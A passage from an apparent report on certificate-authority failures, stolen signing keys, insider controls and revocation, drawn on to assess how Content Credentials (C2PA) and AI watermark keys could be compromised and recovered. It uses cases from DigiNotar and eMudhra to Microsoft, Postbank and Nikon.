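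2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, typically a day.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.
4. The browser checks for enough timestamps from logs it recognises, and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
5. Website owners, or services they hire, search the logs for certificates in their names that they never requested.

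A log's operator could try to delete an awkward entry later, so the log combines all its entries into one hash. With four certificates w, x, y and z, and a hash function H, it calculates

top = H( H(H(w), H(x)), H(H(y), H(z)) )

and signs the result. To prove that the log contains y, the operator supplies H(z) and the combined hash of w and x. Anyone can then recalculate the top value and compare it with the signed one. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so about 30 are enough for a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

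Under Certificate Transparency, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the false certificate before using it against a browser that checks for timestamps, and Google could have found it in the log within about a day. But logging doesn't verify that a certificate is legitimate. A forger can log a false certificate, collect the timestamps and use it until somebody notices and browsers block it.

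A log also can't reveal that someone has stolen the private key behind a genuine certificate, because that certificate belongs in the log. But anyone who finds a leaked key can work out the matching public key and search the logs for it. Ferry and Valadon (2026) did this in *Private key leaks* to look for leaked keys that an attacker could still use to impersonate websites.

### Trustico's stored keys

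Trustico, a British reseller, sold certificates issued by DigiCert. Customers are supposed to generate their own key pairs and send only the public key to be certified, but Trustico's website offered to generate the pairs for them, and Trustico kept copies of the private keys.

In February 2018 Trustico asked DigiCert to revoke about 50,000 certificates. DigiCert wanted evidence of a compromise, so Trustico's chief executive sent it about 23,000 of the customers' private keys by email. Trustico said it had kept the keys in secure storage in case it had to revoke the certificates. Emailing the keys compromised them, even if they had been secure until then, and industry rules then gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the certificates. Thousands of site owners had to replace a certificate at a day's notice.

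A log would not have revealed the problem, because DigiCert had issued every certificate properly. Nobody outside Trustico seems to have known how many keys it held until it sent them. Customers had accepted a convenience that meant a middleman could have impersonated them.

### Eight private keys below 256

An intruder at DigiNotar misused keys, and Trustico leaked its customers' keys. But according to *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026), nobody had publicly shown until October 2026 that outsiders could obtain the private keys of authorities trusted to certify websites. Then a researcher called Wayne found that eight intermediate keys at eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, were numbers small enough to guess.

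The keys used elliptic-curve signatures. The private key is a number d, and the public key is

Q = d × G

where G is a fixed point on a curve and the multiplication means adding G to itself d times. Working out Q from d is quick. Working back from Q to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, as it should have been. One of eMudhra's keys was 4, and the others were 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. To find them, an attacker only had to calculate 1 × G, 2 × G and so on until the answer matched the public key in the certificate. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight on a laptop in less than a second.

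This was not bad luck with random numbers. The chance that a random 384-bit number is below 256 is 256/2³⁸⁴, or 1 in 2³⁷⁶.

The cause was a change to a key ceremony, the scripted and supervised procedure in which an authority creates its most important keys. eMudhra created 24 intermediates on 30 April 2025, according to Markovic (2026), in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone*. It meant to export some of the keys to data centers in the United States and Europe, because some customers wanted them kept there. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Hochstein (2026) in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, the script generated sound keys inside the HSM, then tested the export by encrypting each key, decrypting it and loading it back in. The reloaded copy had the same label as the original but contained different data, and eMudhra's root certified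 that copy.

Hochstein points out the irony that the wish to control where the keys were and the decision to test the export were both meant to improve security. The deeper mistake was certifying a key without checking that it was the intended one. The original and the copy had different public keys, so comparing the public key in each new certificate with the one from the first step would have revealed the swap the same day.

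Several other organisations could have noticed the flaw. Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, certified all eight keys with its own root in May 2025. eMudhra publicly acknowledged that two independent audits also missed the flaw (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). The certificates looked normal because 4 × G is a valid public key. An auditor who watches a ceremony and reads its records won't see the problem without doing the arithmetic.

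Hanno, who develops badkeys, a tool that searches for weak public keys, nearly found the keys earlier. In November 2025 another programmer, Theo Buehler, suggested that badkeys should check for very small private keys. Hanno already scanned every authority's certificate in a public database regularly, and had a script that generated small private keys up to 16. Adding the script's output to the scan would have found the 4. Hanno looked for a more elegant method instead, then got busy with another flaw, and Wayne found the keys eleven months after Buehler's suggestion.

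### Blocked in hours, unresolved for weeks

Wayne reported the problem on 17 October 2026 and proved it by signing a short message with each of the eight keys. According to Mozilla employee Jackson in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so the block also covered the certificates from Sectigo.

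eMudhra says it revoked the certificates within 14 hours of discovery. The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026) puts the researcher's first report at 18:05 UTC, eMudhra's acknowledgement at 21:28 and the last revocation by 09:38 the next morning. That is about twelve hours after the acknowledgement and fifteen and a half after the first report. Either is quick, and nobody seriously disputes this part of the response.

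On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would withdraw from the global website certificate business. According to Greig, its chairman said the business brought in only 1% of revenue and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. The next day Chrome and Mozilla staff complained publicly that eMudhra was late in answering their questions. On 26 October the company apologised for the flaw and promised an independent review, for which it appointed KPMG, as webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reported.

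The browser makers had good reason to keep asking. On 7 November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates from the same ceremony. According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), their key material had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer program outside the HSM, although the keys were not weak. eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own published rules for moving keys. It officially listed the reason for revocation as "cessation of operation", and by 14 November it had not answered a commenter who asked why it hadn't called them compromised.

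Google had meanwhile removed the root above the weak keys and was deciding what to do about another eMudhra root, G1. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that Google decided to restrict G1 because eMudhra had not answered questions about its key handling as Google expected, or shown convincingly that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. The burden of proof was on eMudhra, which seems right when a single bad key can let an attacker impersonate any site.

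Chrome uses the logs to phase out G1. It continues to accept certificates whose earliest log timestamp is no later than 16 November 2026, and rejects those with a later one. Existing sites keep working, and eMudhra can't get around the deadline by backdating a new certificate, because the timestamps come from the logs.

The disruption mostly affected customers who had never used the weak keys. About 30,000 certificates under the removed root needed replacing. eMudhra moved a large group of American customers to G1, and then G1 failed too. InCommon, which supplies certificates to US universities, asked its members to replace their G1 certificates with ones from SSL.com by the end of 16 November.

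### Attempted use and unpatched software

eMudhra's incident report of 10 November gives no known cases of misuse. That may well be true, but eMudhra was in no position to know. An attacker could calculate the keys from public certificates at home, without touching the company's systems, and could have done so at any time in almost 18 months.

The logs provide better evidence. Google said that no website certificate from the eight intermediates had ever appeared in them, so Chrome would not have trusted a forged one by default. This is reassuring for people who use Chrome, Firefox or Safari, which all require logging, but less so for users of other software. Helme lists curl, Python, Java and git among the many programs that by default check neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. The logs also provide no evidence about two of the eight keys, which eMudhra had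 made for signing software, because Certificate Transparency covers only website certificates.

After the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare looked for signs that the weak keys were being used (*4 real?*, 2026). It counted about 22,000 attempts in one week to set up a secure connection with them, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026). In about 160 of these attempts, the certificate named a different site from the one requested, and some of those involved the domains of consumer devices. The total doesn't show how many attackers there were, and many attempts probably came from curious engineers, since anyone could make a certificate with the number 4 and a public test site invited people to try their own software. It also doesn't show what happened before 17 October.

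Cloudflare also sent 50 million probes to visitors of its security-check pages to estimate how many still trusted the weak keys. Antipov (2026), in *HTTPS подделали за считаные минуты. Тысячи устройств продолжают верить фальшивым сертификатам*, reported that thousands of devices did. That is a small share, but people visit such pages mostly with browsers, which were the best protected software, so the count probably misses many of the scripts, servers and household devices that worry Helme.

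Some fixes were slow. Apple's browser and mail program blocked the certificates by 19 October, but the command-line tools on its computers didn't block them until an update on 9 November. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a device that never receives an update could keep trusting them for more than thirteen years.

| Case | What failed | Time until someone noticed | Known scale | What happened next | Could public logs have caught it? |
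|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | A reseller's password | Hours | 9 false certificates | Comodo revoked them and suspended the reseller | Yes, but Comodo was faster |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Its network, and through it the use of its keys | 9 days from the first false certificate; 50 days until the public knew | 531 false certificates; about 300,000 internet addresses | Browsers removed it and it went bankrupt | Yes |
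| Trustico, 2018 | Storage of customers' private keys | Unknown, until Trustico revealed it | About 23,000 keys | DigiCert revoked the certificates within a day | No |
| eMudhra, 2026 | A key ceremony | Almost 18 months | 8 guessable keys, and 8 more handled improperly | Browsers blocked the keys and eMudhra left the business | Only a forged website certificate, not the weak keys |

### Logging, audits and removal under C2PA

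Content Credentials have no full equivalent of Certificate Transparency. Under C2PA's 2025 specification, validators do not check for proof that a certificate is in a public log. If a C2PA authority issued a forger a certificate in a newspaper's name, the newspaper would probably find out only when a forged picture appeared.

C2PA could require authorities to log their intermediate certificates and every certificate that names an organisation. A newspaper could then search the log for certificates in its name. Logging every certificate would be awkward because Google's Pixel phones use a new key for each picture, so a complete log would be enormous and might reveal when people took their photographs. There are far fewer intermediate and organisational certificates, and organisations presumably want people to know their names.

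Audits are another weak point. Some of C2PA's authorities, such as SSL.com, also certify websites and undergo yearly audits for the browser makers. These audits cover the website keys but not necessarily the keys for Content Credentials. eMudhra's experience suggests that more audits of the same kind would not be enough. C2PA could automatically test every authority it lists for weak keys at almost no cost, and so could anyone else, because the certificates are public.

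C2PA controls the trust list, so it can remove a certificate authority, but it has little practice doing so. Browser makers question authorities on a public page where outsiders can join in, and they count a failure to answer against the authority. eMudhra's second set of badly handled keys came to light through that process. C2PA would benefit from something similar, especially since its members include companies that would have to judge their own suppliers or themselves. Google, for instance, helps to run C2PA and operates the authority that certifies its phones.

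### What carries over to content signing

A trust list is about as safe as its weakest member. If a list had twenty authorities, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

and that one could vouch for a forger in the name of any other authority's customers. The IPTC's list of verified news publishers offers some protection, because it names the publishers' own certificates. A false certificate in a broadcaster's name would not be on it, even if the authority that issued it were. The protection works only where a validator uses that list and shows viewers the difference.

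Trustico's mistake is easy to repeat. A publisher with no cryptographer on staff may let a software vendor or reseller generate its signing key, and then cannot know how many copies exist. Publishers should generate the key on their own equipment, or in a cloud HSM account they control, and send the certificate authority only the public key.

Outdated software is a problem for provenance systems too. A photo archive or a newsroom's editing system may include its own copy of the trust list, and if its validator never downloads the new version, it will keep trusting an authority that has been removed from C2PA's official list.

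In some ways a failed certificate authority would do more harm to content signing than to the web. DigiNotar's false certificate was useful only to someone who could intercept Iranian internet traffic, whereas a forger with a false content-signing certificate can post a signed picture and let other people spread it. Chrome could warn its user in Iran because it had a record of the keys Google's sites were supposed to use, but a validator checking a certificate in a newspaper's name usually has nothing to compare it with.

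Removing an authority is also harder to get right for pictures than for websites. A university can replace a website certificate in an afternoon, and nobody needs the old one afterwards. A photographer can't re-sign ten years of published pictures, many of which have been copied to other people's sites. If C2PA ever has to drop an authority, it will need a cut-off date like the one Chrome set for eMudhra, but applied to each picture's timestamp instead of the log's.

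## Stolen signing keys and insider leaks

A company can lose its signing key even if its certificate authority does everything right. Content Credentials are too new to have much history of key theft, but thieves have been stealing software companies' signing keys since at least 2010. Software signing works much like picture signing, with the customer's computer as the validator, so a thief with the private key can make a virus look like the company's own product.

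### Intruders

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's nuclear program. It reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from the people running the equipment (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*). To make Windows accept parts of the worm, its makers signed them with keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies. The certificate authority Verisign revoked the certificates for both keys in July 2010.

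Nobody has publicly established how the keys got out. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky wrote on its site Securelist that thieves might have copied the keys with malware, or an insider might have taken them. Both companies were in the same science park, which made a local thief plausible. But Packet Storm's *Attackers Stole Certificate From Foxconn to Hack Kaspersky With Duqu 2.0* reports that two later spying programs, Duqu and Duqu 2.0, used keys from other Taiwanese companies, C-Media and Foxconn. Many researchers believe that Israel created both programs and built Stuxnet with the United States. A state that can get a different company's key for each operation loses little when an authority revokes one.

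In early 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into the chipmaker Nvidia and published stolen files, including two code-signing certificates with their private keys. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that people were signing malware with them within days. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted signatures from some certificates issued before 29 July 2015, even without a timestamp. Nvidia could have avoided this by destroying the private keys when it stopped using them.

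Attackers can also get new certificates in other companies' names. On 2 April 2026 an attacker contacted the support chat at DigiCert, the certificate authority in the Trustico case, and sent a malicious program disguised as a screenshot. The program gave the attacker access to a support analyst's view of customer accounts, which showed codes that anyone could use to collect certificates DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered.

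DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, according to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026). DigiCert linked 27 of them to the attacker and revoked the others because it couldn't confirm who controlled them. It dealt with one infected computer within a day but missed another for almost two weeks because it had no working security software. Outsiders reported 11 of the 27 after finding malware signed with them, and DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had persisted.

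The attack that came closest to an AI company's signing key reached OpenAI on 31 March 2026, when the automated process that signs its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a popular programming library. That process had access to OpenAI's certificate and to the credentials for notarization, Apple's check of new Mac software before users run it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google blamed a North Korean group for the attack on Axios.

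OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes from the order and timing of the steps that the attacker probably didn't get the certificate. OpenAI replaced it anyway and gave users until 8 May to update. It also reviewed every notarization made with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. That check was possible because a thief would have needed Apple's approval as well as the key. Someone who steals a content-signing key can sign pictures on their own computer without a second company's approval.

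### Microsoft's account-signing key

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the intrusion, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is probably the most detailed public account of a key theft. The key signed tokens, digital passes that show a mail server that someone has logged in, so the group could make its own passes without knowing anyone's password. The group got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

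The key should have stopped working by then. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but the company still replaced keys of this type by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process led to a major outage. No alarm warned staff that an old key was still active. Microsoft had also intended the key only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government mailboxes.

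The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June, a month after the first known access. It had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox activity. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June.

When the Board finished its review nine months later, Microsoft still could not say how or when the group had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider who stole the key during its creation and an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. The group could have reached that file through an engineer's account it had compromised in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The Board objected to the delay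 because customers need to know whether the weakness that exposed a key has been fixed.

Microsoft could measure the damage because the hackers had to present each forged authentication token to its servers, which kept records. Once Microsoft had retired the key, any new signature made with it had to come from the hackers. A company whose content-signing key is stolen has no such records, because validators check pictures on other people's computers.

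### Keys left in the open

Sometimes the main problem is the owner's carelessness. In July 2024 the security company Binarly described a failure it named PKfail in Secure Boot, the system that checks a computer's startup software for a valid signature. A "platform key" controls which signatures the computer accepts. The firmware supplier AMI gave computer makers a test key for development, with a certificate labelled "DO NOT TRUST". Many makers, including Acer, Dell and Gigabyte, shipped products with such test keys anyway.

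Someone then posted the private half of one test key on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, in a file protected by a four-character password. Binarly found the key in more than 200 device models, and found that makers had been shipping products with test keys for about twelve years. C2PA's trust list should prevent an exact repeat, since no authority on it should certify a sample key. Authorities could check for this by comparing each public key they receive with a list of known leaked ones.

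Android device makers also have platform keys, and a program signed with one can ask for nearly complete control of the phone. In late 2022 Google's Android security team disclosed that malware makers had used platform keys from several companies, including Samsung, LG and the chipmaker MediaTek. The companies haven't explained how the keys got out, so thieves may have broken in and taken them. Google advised the companies to replace the keys, look for the cause of the leak and sign fewer programs with platform keys. Samsung said it had issued patches since 2016, when it learned of the problem, which implies that it knew six years before the public did.

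In October 2026, an attacker broke in through the website of Keystone, which makes hardware wallets, small devices that guard their owners' cryptocurrency. The attacker took the shared key that the wallets use to prove they are genuine. A counterfeit with that key could pass Keystone's online check and steal the buyer's money. Because Keystone writes the key permanently into each device during manufacturing, it couldn't replace the key and decided to destroy 18,835 unsold devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

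Keystone discovered the break-in on 20 October and told owners that a wallet delivered before that day is genuine if it passes the check. That advice is doubtful because Keystone hasn't said when the attacker first got in. A camera maker with a shared key would face the same uncertainty about dates, and it couldn't recall the pictures its customers had already published.

### Insiders at Postbank and Coupang

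Postbank, a state-owned South African bank that pays social grants, had to replace about 12 million cards after someone copied its master key, a 36-digit code it used to generate the keys for customers' cards. Somebody had printed the code unencrypted at an old data center in Pretoria, according to the Sunday Times' *Postbank forced to replace 12-million bank cards after employees steal 'master key'* (2020). No single employee was supposed to be able to obtain the key. Inter Press Service's *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key* quotes an explanation that such a key is normally divided among several trusted managers, a protection that is lost once someone prints the whole key.

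A leaked internal audit blamed employees for more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions between March and December 2019, worth R56 million (about $3.2 million). Packet Storm's *South African bank to replace 12m cards after employees stole master key* reported that Postbank expected the new cards to cost more than R1 billion, which is about 18 times the reported theft.

Officials dispute the losses but not the compromise. According to an undated parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, no recipient lost grant money because of the compromised cards, and poor controls in post offices were to blame for fraud. A central bank official later dated the breach to 2021, but this breach can't have happened then because the Sunday Times had reported it in June 2020.

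The central bank ordered Postbank to replace the cards in late 2019 because they depended on a key that had been copied in a single printout. About 450,000 people still used the old cards in September 2025, according to GroundUp's *New deadline for phase-out of SASSA Gold Cards*. Postbank had already missed a deadline that March, which the central bank extended to avoid cutting off people's grants. When the final deadline arrived in August 2026, almost seven years after the order, 70,000 people had yet to collect a new card, according to Bizcommunity's *Don't be in Sassa's black books*.

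A developer who had built part of the login system at Coupang, a South Korean online retailer, left in December 2024 with a signing key and used it to forge the same kind of digital pass that the hackers forged in the Microsoft case. Government investigators concluded that the intrusions began in April 2025 and exposed the names and email addresses of 33.67 million users, according to Biometric Update's *South Korea publishes investigation results into Coupang data breach*. Coupang did not notice until 17 November.

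Replacing the key on the developer's last day would have made the copy useless, but Coupang had no adequate procedure for doing so. Its rules required signing keys to stay in a central key management system, yet the investigators found a current developer keeping one on a laptop. Developers also had access to the live service's key system, and therefore to the keys that protected customers.

### What silence about AI keys is worth

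No AI company appears to have reported the theft of a watermark key or a key that signs its Content Credentials. In the closest known cases, researchers targeted cameras and phones to expose weaknesses.

This is weak evidence that the keys are safe. Outsiders discovered many of the software thefts, often because antivirus companies collect suspicious programs and examine their signatures. Forged pictures rarely get that kind of scrutiny, and a watermark made with a stolen key looks the same as a real one. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone had stolen at least one AI company's watermark key by now, and a 25% chance that the public would have heard about it. Hearing nothing lowers the 20% only to

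(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 16%

If the public would have heard about 90% of such thefts, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 2%. Watermark keys are probably much closer to the first case. The lack of known thefts may also reflect a lack of motive, since the EU's duty to mark AI content took effect only in August 2026 and few people have relied on marks for long.

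### Hardware storage

Since 1 June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and software companies, has required owners of publicly trusted code-signing certificates to generate and keep their private keys in certified hardware, such as an HSM or a USB token. A certificate authority can comply by sending the customer a token with the key already inside, or by checking signed evidence from the customer's own HSM. Before 2023, the requirement covered only the most expensive type of certificate, and many companies kept keys for other certificates in ordinary files.

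The rule protects well against thefts like Nvidia's, because an intruder who copies a company's files no longer gets the key. It wouldn't have helped at DigiCert, where the attacker collected new certificates and could presumably use them with new keys. It also doesn't cover Apple's certificates for Mac developers, so OpenAI could load its key into an automated build. Hardware protects a key only while the key stays inside it, as eMudhra's second set of badly handled keys showed.

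The industry has since shortened the life of certificates. In February 2026 DigiCert cut its maximum from 39 months to 459 days, according to its *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025). This shortens the time a stolen key is useful, as long as the owner creates a new key at each renewal instead of having the old one certified again.

Watermark keys are harder to protect with a hardware security module (HSM). A text generator uses its watermark key for every token, and sending each calculation to an HSM would probably be too slow. The key, or something derived from it, therefore has to be in the memory of ordinary servers, where an intruder or an administrator could copy it. A provider can limit the damage by using different keys for different models or data centers. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends the same for cloud companies' signing keys.

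### Employees who can request a signature

An engineer who runs an AI company's signing service can submit a real photograph as the model's output, and the hardware security module (HSM) will sign it. Some of the usual controls handle this much better than others.

| Control | What it does well | Does it stop an authorised person from getting one false signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware storage | Prevents copying | No |
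| Replacing keys on a schedule and when staff leave | Makes old copies useless | No, if the person still works there |
| Rate limits | Prevent bulk forgery | No |
| Usage logs | Reveal misuse afterwards | No, but they can identify the person |
| Separate duties | Keep one person from controlling every step | Yes, if nobody can send requests to the signer directly |
| Two-person approval | Forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice | Yes, unless the second person approves without looking |

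Two-person approval works well for rare, important actions, such as creating a key or ordering a certificate. A newspaper that signs 200 pictures a day could also use it for every picture. If two editors each spent ten seconds on a picture, they would need a little over an hour of combined working time a day. At the same rate, an AI company that signs a million pictures a day would need nearly 700 full-time reviewers.

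Such a company should require approval for changes to its software instead. The signing service would accept requests only from the image generator, and no engineer could submit a file by hand. Anyone who wanted a false signature would then have to change the generator's code and get a second engineer to approve the change. Duties should also be separated so that the people who write the code can't install it on the live system. Coupang's developers could probably have done so with their access.

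Rate limits do almost nothing to stop a careful insider, who may need only one signature to discredit one video. Random checks are also likely to miss a small number of forgeries. If auditors examine 1% of all signatures, they have a 1% chance of catching a single forgery and about a 39% chance of catching at least one of 50.

A complete comparison is much better. The generator can record a hash of every picture it makes, and the signing service can separately record a hash of every picture it signs. Any signed picture that doesn't appear in the generator's record is either a forgery or a mistake, and software can find it among millions without showing the pictures to anyone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google does something similar with login credentials, recording as many as possible in a database when it issues them so it can recognise one it never issued.

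The comparison works only if the engineer can't alter both records. In a separate series of thefts from Postbank in 2021 and 2022, criminals with privileged access inflated account balances and then deleted the logs. They stole about R109 million, according to TechCentral's *How R109-million Postbank cyberheist was orchestrated*. An AI company should send its records to a system that the signing team can't change, and preferably to an outside organisation as well.

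None of these controls covers a customer who misuses the service's normal features. Someone can upload a real photograph to an AI image editor, ask for a tiny change and receive a picture with a valid signature and watermark. The records match because the generator did produce the file. Unlike a simple watermark, the signed record can show that the picture is an edited version of an earlier one.

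## Revoking a content-signing certificate

A company can recover from a stolen signing key more easily than from a leaked watermark key, because a signature can carry a trusted date. In principle, the company can disown what the thief signed and keep what its own staff signed earlier. It asks its certificate authority to revoke the certificate, but then depends on validators to check for the revocation, and many don't.

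### Four ways to deal with a bad certificate

The oldest method is a revocation list. The authority publishes a signed list of the certificates it has withdrawn, with a date for each, and validators download it. C2PA (2026) tells signing software not to use these lists, because a validator would have to download the whole list from every authority it came across.

In an online status check, the validator queries the authority's server about a single certificate. The server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", along with the period the answer covers. C2PA makes the check optional because the request can show an observer which picture someone is examining. This could be dangerous for a journalist with leaked footage. If the server doesn't respond, the validator notes the failure but doesn't reject the picture. Someone who controls the journalist's network could therefore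 hide a revocation by blocking the request.

With a stapled response, the signing software requests the certificate's status just before it signs and attaches the authority's response to the file. The validator doesn't need a network connection, and nobody learns what it is checking. But the response reflects what the authority knew on the day of signing, so it doesn't change if the authority later discovers that the key was stolen.

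Short-lived certificates rely on expiry instead of revocation. Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software, issues certificates that last about ten minutes. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, a developer logs in, and the software creates a key, gets a certificate for it, signs the program and deletes the key. A thief who breaks in the next day cannot steal the key. The developer's login still needs protection, because anyone who steals it can get a new certificate.

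### How a signature outlives its certificate

Most people check a picture long after its signer's certificate has expired. If the signature has a trusted timestamp, a C2PA validator goes by the timestamp's date instead of today's. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026 (version 2.4 has since followed), requires that:

- the timestamp matches this particular signature
- the timestamp authority's certificate leads back to an entry on the validator's list of trusted timestamp authorities
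- the date falls within the validity period of the timestamp authority's certificate
- the date also falls within the validity period of the signer's certificate

The timestamp remains valid after the timestamp authority's own certificate expires. But C2PA doesn't require validators to check that certificate for revocation, so a stolen timestamping key could be harder to deal with than a stolen signing key. C2PA could remove the authority from the trust list, but that would presumably invalidate its genuine timestamps too.

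A camera that is offline can't get a timestamp when it signs a picture. Other software can add one later in a separate record, which C2PA calls a time-stamp manifest. If a photographer signs a picture offline on 27 February and gets it timestamped on 3 March, the timestamp proves only that the picture existed by 3 March.

### A key stolen on 1 March

Suppose a newspaper signs and timestamps 200 pictures a day. On 1 March a thief copies its key. The newspaper finds out on 1 June, and its certificate authority revokes the certificate that day. By then the thief has signed and timestamped 50 forgeries.

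A revocation carries its own date, and the authority can set that date earlier than the day it acts. The obvious rule is that a signature stands if its timestamp is earlier than the revocation date. Under that rule, the two possible dates lead to these results:

| Picture | Revocation dated 1 June | Revocation dated 1 March | Validator that never checks for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, timestamped 10 February | Valid | Valid | Valid |
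| Honest, timestamped 20 April | Valid | Rejected | Valid |
| Forged, timestamped 20 April | Valid | Rejected | Valid |
| Forged, timestamped 5 June | Rejected | Rejected | Valid |
| Honest or forged, no timestamp | Rejected | Rejected | Valid until the certificate expires |

The June date keeps all 50 forgeries valid. The March date rejects them, along with everything the newspaper signed in those 92 days:

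92 × 200 = 18,400 honest pictures

That is 368 genuine pictures for every forgery. A stock photo agency might reasonably prefer the June date. The March date is probably better for a newspaper, since one forged picture of a massacre could do more harm than thousands of missing credentials. The newspaper can also repair some of the damage by re-signing the genuine pictures in its archive with a new key. Copies on other sites will still fail validation, and C2PA advises software not to display information from a failed record, or to display it only with a warning.

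The newspaper also has to know when the theft happened. Microsoft never established when its account-signing key was stolen. A newspaper in the same position would have to date the revocation from the day it created the key, which could invalidate the signatures on years of work. Frequent key changes limit the loss. If the newspaper had used a new key and certificate each month and destroyed the old key, a thief who copied the March key and then lost access could have put at most 31 days of work, or 6,200 pictures, in doubt.

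Authorities have sometimes chosen the wrong revocation date. In *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) measured revocation in Windows code signing, where timestamps work in much the same way. Authorities took more than five months on average to revoke a certificate after malware signed with it had appeared. In some cases they set a revocation date later than the malware's timestamp, so Windows continued to accept the malware. These measurements are old, and the rules on storing code-signing keys have since become stricter.

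### What C2PA validators do with the answers

Backdating the revocation to March may not stop validators from accepting the forgery. On 20 April the authority doesn't yet know about the theft, so its server will return "good" if the thief requests the certificate's status. The thief can staple that response to the forgery. Under the C2PA specification, a stapled "good" response that fits the timestamp establishes that the certificate was not revoked at the time of signing. The validator may also check online for additional assurance, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't, it won't detect the revocation, whatever date the authority gave it.

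A stapled answer can also let forgeries signed after the revocation pass the revocation check. If the authority's answers last a week, an answer the thief collects on 31 May is valid for any timestamp up to 7 June. The thief can also leave the answer out, because a validator that finds no status information is allowed to skip the online check. If the certificate provides no way to check its status, the validator must treat it as unrevoked.

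The online check has the opposite problem. Under the specification, when the server answers "revoked", a picture passes only if its timestamp predates the revocation and falls within the period the answer covers. An answer from 1 July might cover the following week, so an honest picture from 10 February would fail even though it predates the theft. Read literally, the same passage also rejects an old picture when a fresh answer is "good", which surely isn't intended.

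This doesn't fit C2PA's stated aim, because its security guidance says revocation can apply to only some signatures, depending on their timestamps. The specification already has a simpler rule for authorities' certificates, under which the validator checks whether the certificate was revoked at the time in the timestamp. If that rule also covered signers, and validators had to get an up-to-date revocation status for any picture that matters, they would reject signatures timestamped after the revocation date and still accept earlier ones. Trust list entries can also carry an end date, after which validators reject newly timestamped signatures, much like the cut-off Chrome set for eMudhra.

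### Nikon's recall

Nikon faced the choice of dates in September 2025, after a photographer showed that its Z6III camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. Nikon had released the signing feature on 27 August and confirmed the problem on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reported that Nikon emailed its customers to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

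Customers who had done nothing wrong lost their credentials too, but Nikon had little choice. The flaw had been there from the first day, and the same camera signed real and fake pictures, so no cut-off date could separate them. The loss was small because the service was only weeks old. If a flaw like this were discovered after five years, the same decision would invalidate the credentials on five years of photographs.

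When Nikon suspended the service, it only prevented new users from installing certificates. Even after Nikon withdrew the certificates, a camera that already had one could keep signing until it synced with Nikon's cloud, which removed the certificate. Certificates that expired after a month would have stopped these cameras without a connection, but they would also stop photographers on long assignments without internet access from signing their photos.

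Validators were the larger problem. PetaPixel found that the available tools could check for revocation but didn't by default. When the photographer, Adam Horshack, forced a check, his fake pictures failed, but they still appeared valid to anyone using the default settings. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default. He also said Nikon had done "everything they possibly could", which seems fair. The specification that C2PA published four months later still left the online check optional.

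### Signatures that cover nothing

All of this assumes that a timestamped signature proves what the picture looked like on the stamped date. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2 October 2026) showed that it may not.

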